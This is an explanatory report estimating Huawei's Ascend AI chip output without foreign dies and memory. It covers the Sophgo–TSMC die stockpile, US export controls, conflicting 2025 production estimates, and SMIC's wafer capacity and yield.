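# How many Ascend AI chips Huawei can make without foreign dies and memory

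## What an Ascend chip is made of and what the Sophgo case showed

Huawei, a technology company based in Shenzhen, designs the Ascend line of AI processors, China's main domestic alternative to the chips of Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market. US export controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy and what factories outside China can make for Huawei. China's AI companies therefore depend a good deal on how many Ascends Chinese factories can make. That number is hard to establish from outside. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000, and even an exact count of shipments would not show how many Huawei could make without foreign parts, because many Ascends contain silicon from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

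### From wafer to finished chip

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, points out in its 2026 analysis of Huawei that "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or the finished device that a customer buys. An Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip of 2024, has one logic die, which does the calculating, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data and feed it to the logic die quickly. The logic die and memory sit side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring that connects them.

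Logic dies come from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Huawei has used TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry in the world, and SMIC, the most advanced in China. Both can run a 7nm-class process, the kind used to make the 910B. ("7nm" is a trade label for a certain density of transistors and no longer the width of anything on the die.) The 7nm class is close to SMIC's limit, because export controls deny it the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that foundries elsewhere use for finer work. TSMC moved to finer processes years ago. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips at about 224 million.

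Foundries print dies on silicon discs called wafers and state their capacity in wafers per month. The number of usable dies per wafer depends on the size of the die and the yield, which is the share of dies that work. The 910B's logic die covers 665.61 square millimetres. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. At 80 dies per wafer, a production line running 1,000 wafers a month for Ascends would print 80,000 logic dies a month, of which 40,000 would work at a 50% yield.

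Yield depends heavily on die size because defects land at random across the wafer, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. According to CSIS, about 41.5% of the large Nvidia processors made on TSMC's 7nm process in 2020 were free of defects, while at roughly the same defect rate, more than 90% of Apple's much smaller phone processors worked. SMIC's yield on Ascend dies is contested because they are large.

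A single die can only reach about 850 square millimetres, and yield falls steeply well before that. Designers who want more computing power in one package therefore place several dies side by side, as Nvidia does in its Blackwell chips. Huawei did the same with the Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, which joins two 910B logic dies. A 910C uses twice as much wafer as a 910B, so a total that counts each as one "Ascend" is a poor guide to how much silicon Huawei needed.

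The memory has a different set of suppliers. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies and connecting them through the stack. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are among the few companies that do this in large volumes. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only now ramping up HBM production. According to Epoch AI's figures, a 910C carries 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each, and Huawei has so far met most of that need from foreign stock.

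The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the logic dies and the memory into one device. China is better placed here, because firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. But industry sources told CSIS that the packaging yield for the 910C was roughly 75% in early 2025, and a failure at this stage can waste two good logic dies along with their memory.

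### The Sophgo case

Before 2020 Huawei did not need SMIC to make its AI chips. It planned to have TSMC produce a 7nm AI processor that year. The US government then tightened its restrictions to stop foreign factories that use American technology from making chips for Huawei, and TSMC says it has supplied nothing to the company since mid-September 2020. Further US controls in October 2022 and October 2023 were meant to stop all Chinese designers of advanced AI chips from using TSMC. Together, these rules should have left SMIC as the only manufacturer of Huawei's AI chips.

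In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see who made the parts, opened at least one of Huawei's top AI accelerators and found a 910B made by TSMC. Bloomberg Law reported the finding on 22 October in *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Huawei replied that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the 2020 rules took effect, according to Fortune (2024). That statement does not rule out that somebody else had placed the order.

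The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Sophgo denied that October that it had any business relationship with Huawei, but TSMC still stopped shipping to it. According to Taipei Times (2025), TSMC's annual report disclosed that the company had told authorities in Washington and Taipei that a chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company. In November, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7nm or better that could be used for AI.

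The public evidence against Sophgo is the matching design and statements from officials, most of them anonymous. CSIS cites a Taiwanese official who acknowledged to the *New York Times* that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei". Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, told Reuters that TSMC should have refused the order on the design alone, since the die was plainly for AI and the customer was headquartered in China.

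In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei. It also issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires a foundry to presume that any advanced chip it exports needs a US licence, unless it has carried out specified checks or the designer is on an approved list. A front company can therefore no longer obtain such chips just because the authorities don't know about it. According to CSIS, the rule would "likely" make it impossible for Chinese companies to get advanced AI chips from TSMC, even through shell companies.

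This was too hopeful, at least about Chinese designers in general. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out in a July letter to the Commerce Department that the Foundry Rule does not itself require licences. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the separate AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Warren argued that this had reopened the route Huawei used. In August John Moolenaar (2026), chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the department to confirm that the Foundry Rule still applied, though he noted that many in the industry already behaved as if it did.

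The department has since introduced tighter rules, which took effect on 19 November 2026. TSMC responded by halting affected Chinese orders at 16nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Those customers can generally still order 28nm and 40nm chips if the designs use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7nm process until 19 November, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements. The report does not name Huawei among those designers.

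Accounts conflict on whether TSMC has paid a penalty. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more, because the law allows up to twice the value of the offending transactions, but there had been no public action by then. That October, Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* stated that TSMC had been fined $1 billion. In a December letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" but did not name a sum.

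The claim that TSMC was fined a billion dollars is almost certainly wrong. In February 2026, the Commerce Department's export control office, BIS, announced a penalty of about $252 million against the equipment maker Applied Materials and called it the second-highest in its history (BIS, 2026). The hard disk maker Seagate had paid $300 million in 2023, so a billion-dollar fine on TSMC would have made the Applied Materials penalty the third-highest. Warren's letter of July 2026 still cited only the report that TSMC could face a fine. A smaller or later penalty remains possible, but there is no good evidence of one.

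### How many dies Huawei obtained

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B logic dies and that Huawei had all of them. A month later, Heim put the figure at nearly 3 million. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts it at more than 2.9 million and calls the stockpile Huawei's "Die Bank". The three figures are compatible, since the officials gave only a minimum, but they may not be independent. None of the three sources has published an order book or an invoice.

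Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo in 2024. Without TSMC's actual price and yield, that figure fits either 2 million or 2.9 million good dies. If 60% of the dies on each wafer worked, or 48 out of 80, then 2 million good dies would take about 42,000 wafers, which comes to $12,000 per wafer. 2.9 million would take about 60,000 wafers, at a little over $8,000 each. The estimate may also leave out some purchases, because it covers only 2024 and Moolenaar's committee dates the deliveries to both 2023 and 2024. The $500 million is also exactly half of the $1 billion fine that Reuters described as twice the value of the transactions, so the two figures could well have a common origin.

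Each 910C uses two dies, so 2 million dies are enough for 1 million chips, or 750,000 if 75% survive packaging. Similarly, 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million chips, or just under 1.1 million at the same packaging yield.

These figures are upper limits. Huawei had already used some of the dies in 910Bs, where TechInsights found one in 2024, so those dies can't go into 910Cs. A million 910Cs would also need about 8 million stacks of memory, though CSIS thought Huawei had probably bought enough before the US introduced memory controls in December 2024. The least certain figure is the share lost in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80% survive, which would raise the estimate from 750,000 to 800,000.

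### What the 910C teardown added

TechInsights (2025) had finished its first analyses of a 910C by August 2025. The results, which became public on 3 October, showed TSMC dies in "multiple samples" of the chip, together with an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Epoch AI identifies most of Huawei's stockpiled Samsung memory as HBM2E, which was already behind the leading edge when Huawei bought it.

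TSMC answered that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology", and that it had halted production and sales since then. TSMC has an obvious interest in saying so, but its account fits the rest of the evidence, because Huawei was still building its flagship from existing stock a year after the shipments stopped.

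A teardown is very good evidence of who made the die and memory in the chip examined, whatever the label on the package says, and finding the same contents in several samples makes a freak result unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about a whole year's production. Suppose TechInsights had opened five 910Cs, drawn at random from everything Huawei shipped, and found TSMC dies in all five. Even if SMIC had supplied 45% of the total, that result would turn up about one time in twenty. The real samples were probably less informative than a random draw, because chips that reach a laboratory together may well come from the same batch. They also reflect what Huawei had in stock when it assembled them, which could be quite different from what SMIC was making by the time TechInsights published.

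So Moolenaar went too far when he suggested in his letter that Huawei's flagship "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea". Even Patel and colleagues, who emphasize the Die Bank as much as anyone, count dies from both TSMC and SMIC in Huawei's output. They claim that without the TSMC dies, the totals for 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower. In September 2025 they expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months, and Epoch AI also models it as used up by the end of 2026.

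Huawei's access to TSMC may not have ended with Sophgo. Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies in 2025. But they did not report any new supply of Ascend dies, and both the Foundry Rule and the November 2026 rules target that kind of order. If Huawei can no longer refill its stockpile of TSMC dies, each one it put into an Ascend in 2024 or 2025 raised that year's total but left one fewer for later years. Estimating what Chinese factories can make therefore requires knowing how many of the finished chips used dies from the stockpile.

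## Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, from 200,000 to 800,000 chips

The lowest public estimate of Huawei's 2025 output came from the US government, and it may be the only one that excludes chips with TSMC dies. In early June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips. *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), a news item from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, describes these as chips such as those used in AI training or smartphones, so it is hard to tell which chips he was counting.

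At a House hearing on 12 June, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, whether this was the government's formal estimate and whether it meant Huawei's AI chips or all Chinese ones. Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025" would be "at or below 200,000", according to Ramish Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* (2025), and that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. He also warned against "a false sense of security", as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

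### The case for 200,000

Kessler gave no method for the estimate in the exchange that Zafar reports, and the department does not seem to have published one. "Capacity" could mean what the factories could make or what Huawei would finish, though the remark about deliveries suggests finished chips. Kessler's answer also leaves open how many would be 910Cs, which need twice the silicon of a 910B, and whether a chip assembled in China around a Taiwanese die would count.

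Moolenaar took the figure to mean domestic production. In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on China, he wrote that the department expected Huawei to "indigenously manufacture" no more than 200,000 Ascends. He was paraphrasing Lutnick's Senate testimony, so the wording is weak evidence of what the department meant. But the number is much easier to believe if it covers only domestic production. The TSMC stockpile was enough for about 750,000 910Cs even after packaging losses, so a ceiling of 200,000 on all Ascends would have meant Huawei leaving most of the stockpile unused during a shortage.

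200,000 is plausible as a ceiling on chips with Chinese dies. The 910Cs that TechInsights opened contained TSMC silicon, and Huawei's roadmap for 2026 also supports a low figure. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that both versions of the Ascend 950 have less processing power than the 910C they follow. He thinks this could mean that SMIC made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies. Epoch AI's milder explanation is that Huawei moved from two dies of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400 because smaller dies yield better. That implies SMIC had trouble with the large die but not that it made none.

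### The middle estimates

In late September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to people familiar with its plans (*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, carried by Gulf News, 2025). That implies around 300,000 in 2025, which matches other figures in the report. Huawei had told customers it would have 200,000 910Cs to sell by the end of the year, with about 100,000 more reserved for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects.

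The same people gave totals in dies, up to 1 million for 2025 and 1.6 million for 2026. The 2026 total exactly matches the planned products, since 600,000 910Cs need 1.2 million dies and 100,000 units of a planned four-die successor need another 400,000. Guesses would be unlikely to fit together this well, so the figures probably came from a real production plan. Huawei could still miss that plan, as it had struggled to deliver 910Cs for much of 2025, although output improved over the summer.

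These figures do not measure what China can make alone. Bloomberg's sources said the die totals included inventory, and much of Huawei's inventory came from TSMC.

McGuire's median case for 2025 is 400,000 910Cs. He took this figure from the top of a range of 300,000 to 400,000, which he attributes to sources familiar with Huawei's plans, and did not model the factories himself. He treated it as the high end of the public estimates, although higher ones already existed.

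### The estimates of 700,000 and above

According to TrendForce, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported by early June that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025 to customers including ByteDance and state telecom companies. In May, TechNode relayed a forecast of 700,000 chips from Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, covering the 910A, 910B and 910C. Including the 910A is odd, because TSMC was its only manufacturer and stopped making it in 2020, so any shipments in 2025 would have had to come from very old stock.

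Rakesh also put the 910C's yield at about 30%. A yield that low would be a serious obstacle if Huawei had to get all its dies from SMIC, but it matters less for a total that includes the TSMC stockpile, because Huawei already had those dies.

Patel and colleagues, who give the most detailed of the high estimates, put shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. They argue that Huawei had plenty of logic dies from TSMC and SMIC combined, and a large stock of foreign memory. They thought it could have made more than 805,000 chips with more memory.

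They published in September, so their figures for the last few months of 2025 were forecasts. Epoch AI, looking back from 2026, estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025. This somewhat supports the higher range, but probably not independently, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for memory production elsewhere in the same analysis.

### Putting the estimates in the same units

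Much of the gap between the middle and high estimates arises because some count only 910Cs and others count all Ascend chips. The table converts each estimate into the number of logic dies in the finished chips. Where a source does not split its total between 910Bs and 910Cs, the table gives a range, from one die per chip (all 910Bs) to two (all 910Cs).

| Estimate for 2025 | Finished chips | Logic dies in them |
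|---|---|---|
| Kessler's ceiling, from Zafar | At most 200,000 Ascends | At most 400,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources, from Gulf News | About 300,000 910Cs | About 600,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 910Cs | 800,000 |
| Mizuho, from TechNode | 700,000 Ascends | 700,000 to 1.4 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 Ascends | 800,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs | About 1.46 million |

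The last figure assumes that the 152,000 chips other than 910Cs have one die each: 653,000 × 2 + 152,000 = 1,458,000.

Bloomberg's sources allowed for up to 1 million dies in 2025, and 300,000 910Cs, at two dies each, account for only 600,000 of them. If Huawei put the other 400,000 into 910Bs, it would have finished 700,000 Ascends, the same as Mizuho's forecast. Nobody has reported that it did so, and some of those dies may have stayed in stock. Still, it makes most sense to compare the Bloomberg figures with those of Patel and colleagues by dies, and the gap between 1 million and 1.46 million dies is much smaller than the gap between 300,000 and 805,000 chips. But Patel and colleagues still estimate more than twice as many 910Cs as Bloomberg's sources do.

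The official ceiling is also compatible with the high totals if it covers only chips with SMIC dies. If nearly all of the 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 were 910Bs with one die each, the chips from 2024 and 2025 would contain about 2 million dies. Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million if a quarter of all dies were lost in packaging, and Patel and colleagues estimate that the TSMC stockpile held more than 2.9 million. So Huawei could have shipped 805,000 Ascends in 2025 without using any SMIC dies. It almost certainly did use some, but the total is weak evidence of how many.

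This reconciliation is an inference, and Patel and colleagues would not accept it. They call the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" because, they argue, a small share of SMIC's advanced production would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies. If they are right, the official ceiling was too low even for domestic dies. However, they were describing what SMIC could produce by early 2026, not what it delivered in 2025.

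McGuire seems to misreport their work. According to him, SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. The September report estimates 805,000 finished chips for 2025. Its figure of 250,000 to 300,000 is for 910Cs in 2026, and is based on the memory that CXMT alone could supply that year. The 1.5 million probably comes from a passage in which Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to produce 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, more than Huawei had the memory to finish. McGuire may have had another SemiAnalysis publication in mind, but he most likely combined the logic output for 2025 with the memory limit for 2026.

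McGuire describes his high case of 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, but it was slightly below the SemiAnalysis figure and close to what the *Wall Street Journal* had reported months earlier. His "aggressive" case is therefore an ordinary high estimate for 2025. That doesn't undermine the calculation he makes with it, which later mattered in the argument over Nvidia's exports.

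### The dispute over H200 sales

Opponents of chip exports were the first to use the 200,000 figure. In July 2025 Nvidia was applying to resume sales of the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Moolenaar cited Kessler's estimate in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China and argued that blocking the H20 was unlikely to shift demand to Chinese chips, because Chinese companies could not make enough of them. He compared Huawei's 200,000 chips with the more than 14 million AI chips he said US companies would deploy that year. The 14 million looks too high, since McGuire puts Nvidia's 2025 production at about 4.5 million and Google's at around 3 million, but Huawei's output would still be small compared with a much lower US total.

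In December the administration seems to have been using a far larger estimate. On the 8th, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. Bloomberg's *Trump's Reprieve for Nvidia's H200 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reports that US officials had concluded that Huawei would be capable of producing "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, and that its CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of these chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. Bloomberg's source for both conclusions is one anonymous person familiar with the deliberations.

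The administration argued that if Huawei could supply China's AI companies anyway, refusing to sell would only give Huawei the market. Selling the H200 while keeping newer chips for American customers would preserve a US lead of about 18 months and encourage Chinese developers to keep building on American technology. The argument is reasonable if the production estimate is right. Bloomberg had reported in September that Chinese companies needed millions of AI chips, so Huawei could meet much of the demand with a few million 910Cs but not with 300,000.

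But the production estimate is hard to accept. Even 2 million 910Cs would be more than three times the 600,000 that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026, and ten times Kessler's ceiling for 2025. The officials may have considered only the supply of logic dies. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it could pair every available logic die with memory, but they expected it to make far fewer. If the officials used a similar estimate, "a few million" would be the number of chips Huawei had enough logic dies for, not the number it could finish and sell. There is no public evidence of how they reached the figure.

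Moolenaar challenged the decision four days after the announcement, in a December letter published by the House Select Committee on China. He pointed out that the CloudMatrix beats Nvidia's system only by using more than five times as many chips, and argued that total computing power was the better measure. He doubted that China could produce the 910C domestically at scale "or even at all", and asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the decision.

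McGuire tried to show that Huawei was no threat to Nvidia even on generous assumptions. In his high case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, all 910Cs. He assumes Nvidia makes 4.5 million, the middle of a range given by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, with 80% from the Blackwell generation and 20% from the older Hopper. He multiplies the number of each type of chip by its total processing performance, a measure in US export rules of how many calculations a chip can do per second. On this measure, Huawei's chips together have about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Since Huawei makes nearly 18% as many chips, the result implies that each is a little over a quarter as powerful as the average Nvidia chip.

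| McGuire's high case | Huawei's chips | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | About 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.125 million | About 2% |

The share falls because McGuire expects Nvidia's chips to improve much faster than Huawei's. His median case halves Huawei's output, which puts the share under 3% in 2025. Kessler's estimate of 200,000 chips would put it at little more than 1%. The calculation uses the manufacturers' advertised performance, and McGuire argues that Huawei would compare worse on real performance. He cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100.

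The gap between the 200,000 and 800,000 estimates makes little difference to a comparison with Nvidia's worldwide output, but it matters much more to the question the White House was asking, which was how much of the Chinese market Huawei could fill. McGuire's better argument on that point is his calculation that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could otherwise produce until 2028 or 2029.

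Sales on that scale do not seem to have happened. Within days of the announcement, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026 that there had been "very few shipments", according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. In November the committee released records of licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, though it was unclear how many had arrived, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The licences cover more chips than Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship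 in 2025.

Kessler's written testimony for the July hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), does not update his estimate of Huawei's output. An account of the hearing by Legis1, a political news service, does not include a new figure either. The June 2025 ceiling therefore appears to be the last estimate of Ascend production that a US official has given on the record.

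## Whether SMIC can replace the dies that came from TSMC

SMIC can probably make enough logic dies to replace TSMC's, mainly because Huawei has switched to a smaller die that is easier to make. How many SMIC had made by the end of 2025 is much less clear, because the stockpile of TSMC dies could have covered nearly everything Huawei shipped until then.

Patel and colleagues think TSMC supplied 2.9 million logic dies. The Ascend chips they count for 2024 and 2025 needed roughly 2.4 to 2.8 million, depending on packaging losses and the mix of chips. If TSMC supplied only 2 million, the minimum officials gave CSIS, SMIC would have had to make 400,000 to 800,000 working dies over the two years.

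This shows only what was possible. McGuire suggests that few or none of these dies came from SMIC, which is consistent with his median forecast that Huawei would make 400,000 910Cs in 2025 and 500,000 in 2026. With packaging losses and about 500,000 dies for the 2024 chips, that output would use up almost exactly 2.9 million dies. But it is hard to believe that none came from SMIC, because a source gave CSIS a yield for SMIC's 910B dies, which could be known only if SMIC had been making them.

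Patel and colleagues think SMIC was producing in volume, and they forecast that it would make about 2.5 million dies in 2025. Whether SMIC could have made that many depends on how many wafers it could process, how many dies on each wafer worked, and how many wafers it used for Ascend chips.

### SMIC's capacity

In early 2025 SMIC could process about 20,000 wafers a month at 7nm, according to CSIS, all of them at a Shanghai factory called SN2. It had enough Dutch lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month across SN2 and an older factory, SN1. But it lacked American equipment for etching, deposition and inspection, and the shortage of inspection tools also made it harder to improve yield.

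Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei solved this by moving equipment to SN2 from two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and from its own factory in Dongguan. SiEn and Pensun had been able to buy the tools by telling US suppliers that they would make only less advanced chips and had no affiliation with Huawei. They completed the sale to SMIC in the first quarter of 2025, and SMIC then aimed for 50,000 wafers a month at 7nm by the end of the year. Patel and colleagues forecast a similar 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative.

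Nikkei reported a much lower number in February 2026. Its sources put China's entire 7nm and 5nm output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). These figures are monthly, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

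The time SMIC takes to process a wafer could explain some of the gap. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Wafers coming out in February 2026 would therefore have started in mid-2025, before much of the new capacity was ready. But if SMIC had been adding capacity steadily since the spring, output should already have been well above 20,000, so SMIC probably missed its target.

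Because the production cycle is so long, 20,000 is also the right figure to use for 2025. If production took as long that year, almost every SMIC die in a chip finished in 2025 came from a wafer started before May.

Factories outside SMIC could eventually add a lot of capacity. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open by the end of 2026 and could together exceed SMIC's existing capacity on similar lines. It is unclear who owns the plants, and Huawei told the Financial Times that it had no plans for its own.

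There is little sign that these plants are producing Ascend dies in volume. TrendForce describes one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot lines, and says another, Dongguan Guangmao, is aiming for chips more advanced than 10nm. DIGITIMES counts nine fabs at three companies in this network, five of them at SiEn. But SiEn sold tools to SMIC, so adding its nominal capacity to SMIC's would count some equipment twice.

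Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can reportedly make 7nm-class chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that SMIC is licensing its two latest 7nm-class processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. If Hua Hong takes as long as SMIC to make chips, most of those wafers will not become finished chips until 2027.

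### The dispute over yield

A source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 910B dies on each SMIC wafer were fully functional, a yield of 20%. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that the yield on SMIC's AI chips had risen to about 40%. Mizuho analyst Vijay Rakesh estimated the 910C's yield at about 30%.

CSIS's industry sources said that the Financial Times was wrong and that the yield was still 20%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work but perform below specification, for which Huawei has few buyers. Rakesh's figure might be the Financial Times estimate after packaging losses, since a 40% die yield and a 75% packaging yield give 30% overall, but there is no evidence that he calculated it this way.

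The yield of another SMIC customer's dies supports the lower figure. Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, miss their targets. These include dies that miss their intended frequency or voltage, some of which Cambricon could still use in weaker products. If Huawei's dies are similar, a source who counted the weaker but usable dies could easily report a yield well above 20%.

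The dispute matters less for small production runs than for large ones. Huawei needs 400,000 dies for 200,000 910Cs, at two dies each, or about 533,000 good dies if a quarter of the packages fail. At 16 good dies per wafer, that takes about 33,000 wafers a year, or 14% of annual capacity at 20,000 wafers a month. The table repeats the calculation for other yields and for 800,000 chips.

| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafers for 200,000 910Cs | Share of 20,000 wafers a month | Share needed for 800,000 910Cs |
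|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 33,000 | 14% | 56% |
| 30% | 24 | 22,000 | 9% | 37% |
| 40% | 32 | 17,000 | 7% | 28% |

So even at the lowest yield, SMIC had enough capacity to exceed the official ceiling of 200,000 chips for 2025. If the ceiling was right for chips with Chinese dies, SMIC must have used most of its 7nm wafers for other products. Patel and colleagues reject the ceiling, but they also write that a "relatively low percentage" of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend dies, which the ceiling also implies.

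That low percentage is harder to reconcile with the 2.5 million dies they expected from SMIC in 2025. At 20% yield, making those dies would take about 156,000 wafers, or 65% of SMIC's annual capacity at 20,000 wafers a month. At 40% yield, it would still take about a third. The same article estimates that Huawei could have finished only 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 even with memory for every die, including those from TSMC. SMIC very likely made far fewer than 2.5 million dies.

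Patel and colleagues also claim that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". This can't be right, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million 910B dies, including defective ones. They probably meant millions per year, since 20,000 wafers a month would give 3.8 million good dies a year at 20% yield and 7.7 million at 40%.

Their more modest claim is that SMIC could make over a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. If they mean a million a year, this is plausible at the higher yield of 40%. With 9% of 45,000 wafers a month, SMIC would make about 1.6 million good dies a year at that yield, but fewer than 800,000 at 20%.

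CSIS considers an extreme case in which SMIC reaches 50,000 wafers a month and uses them all for Ascends. SMIC would then produce 4 million dies a month, of which 800,000 would work, enough for 400,000 910Cs before packaging losses. CSIS thinks SMIC is unlikely to do this because Huawei needs the same process for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers.

### Why a smaller die helps

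The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land at random with an average density D. A die of area A then has D × A defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

yield = exp(−D × A)

Epoch AI applies this to the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres, and assumes that 70% of the dies work, which implies about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre. At the same density, the 910B's die of about 665 square millimetres would have 1.73 defects on average and a yield of 18%. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, each of which would have a yield of 35%.

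The 70% is an assumption, at the top of the 50–70% range that CSIS gives for SMIC's phone processors. The results for large dies are very sensitive to this assumption.

| Yield on a 137 mm² phone processor | Implied yield on the 910B die | Implied yield on the 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 13% |
| 70% | 18% | 35% |
| 83% | 40% | 58% |

Under this model, CSIS's 20% yield for the 910B roughly matches the top of its own range for phone processors, while the Financial Times's 40% would require about 83% of phone processors to work. The model is crude. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies untouched than the formula predicts, and designers can often switch off a faulty part of an AI chip and sell the rest. These effects make 40% more plausible than the table suggests, but 20% is still the better estimate for early 2025.

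Smaller dies also fit more closely on a wafer. A standard approximation that allows for space lost at the edge gives 80 dies per wafer for the 910B, the same as CSIS's count, and about 143 for the 950. At yields of 18% and 35%, a wafer holds about 14 good 910B dies or 50 good 950 dies. Both the 910C and the 950 use two dies, so switching to the 950 would let Huawei make about three and a half times as many chips from each wafer. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also identifies smaller dies, combined through advanced packaging, as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

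The real gain is probably smaller, because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, N+3, rather than the N+2 process it used for its earlier 7nm chips. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a phone processor made on N+3 and found that the finest layer of wiring was 19% tighter than on N+2. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to make that layer by quadruple patterning, which adds steps and leaves less room for misalignment. Ahmad and Wagner did not measure yield, but a harder process may well have more defects per square centimetre.

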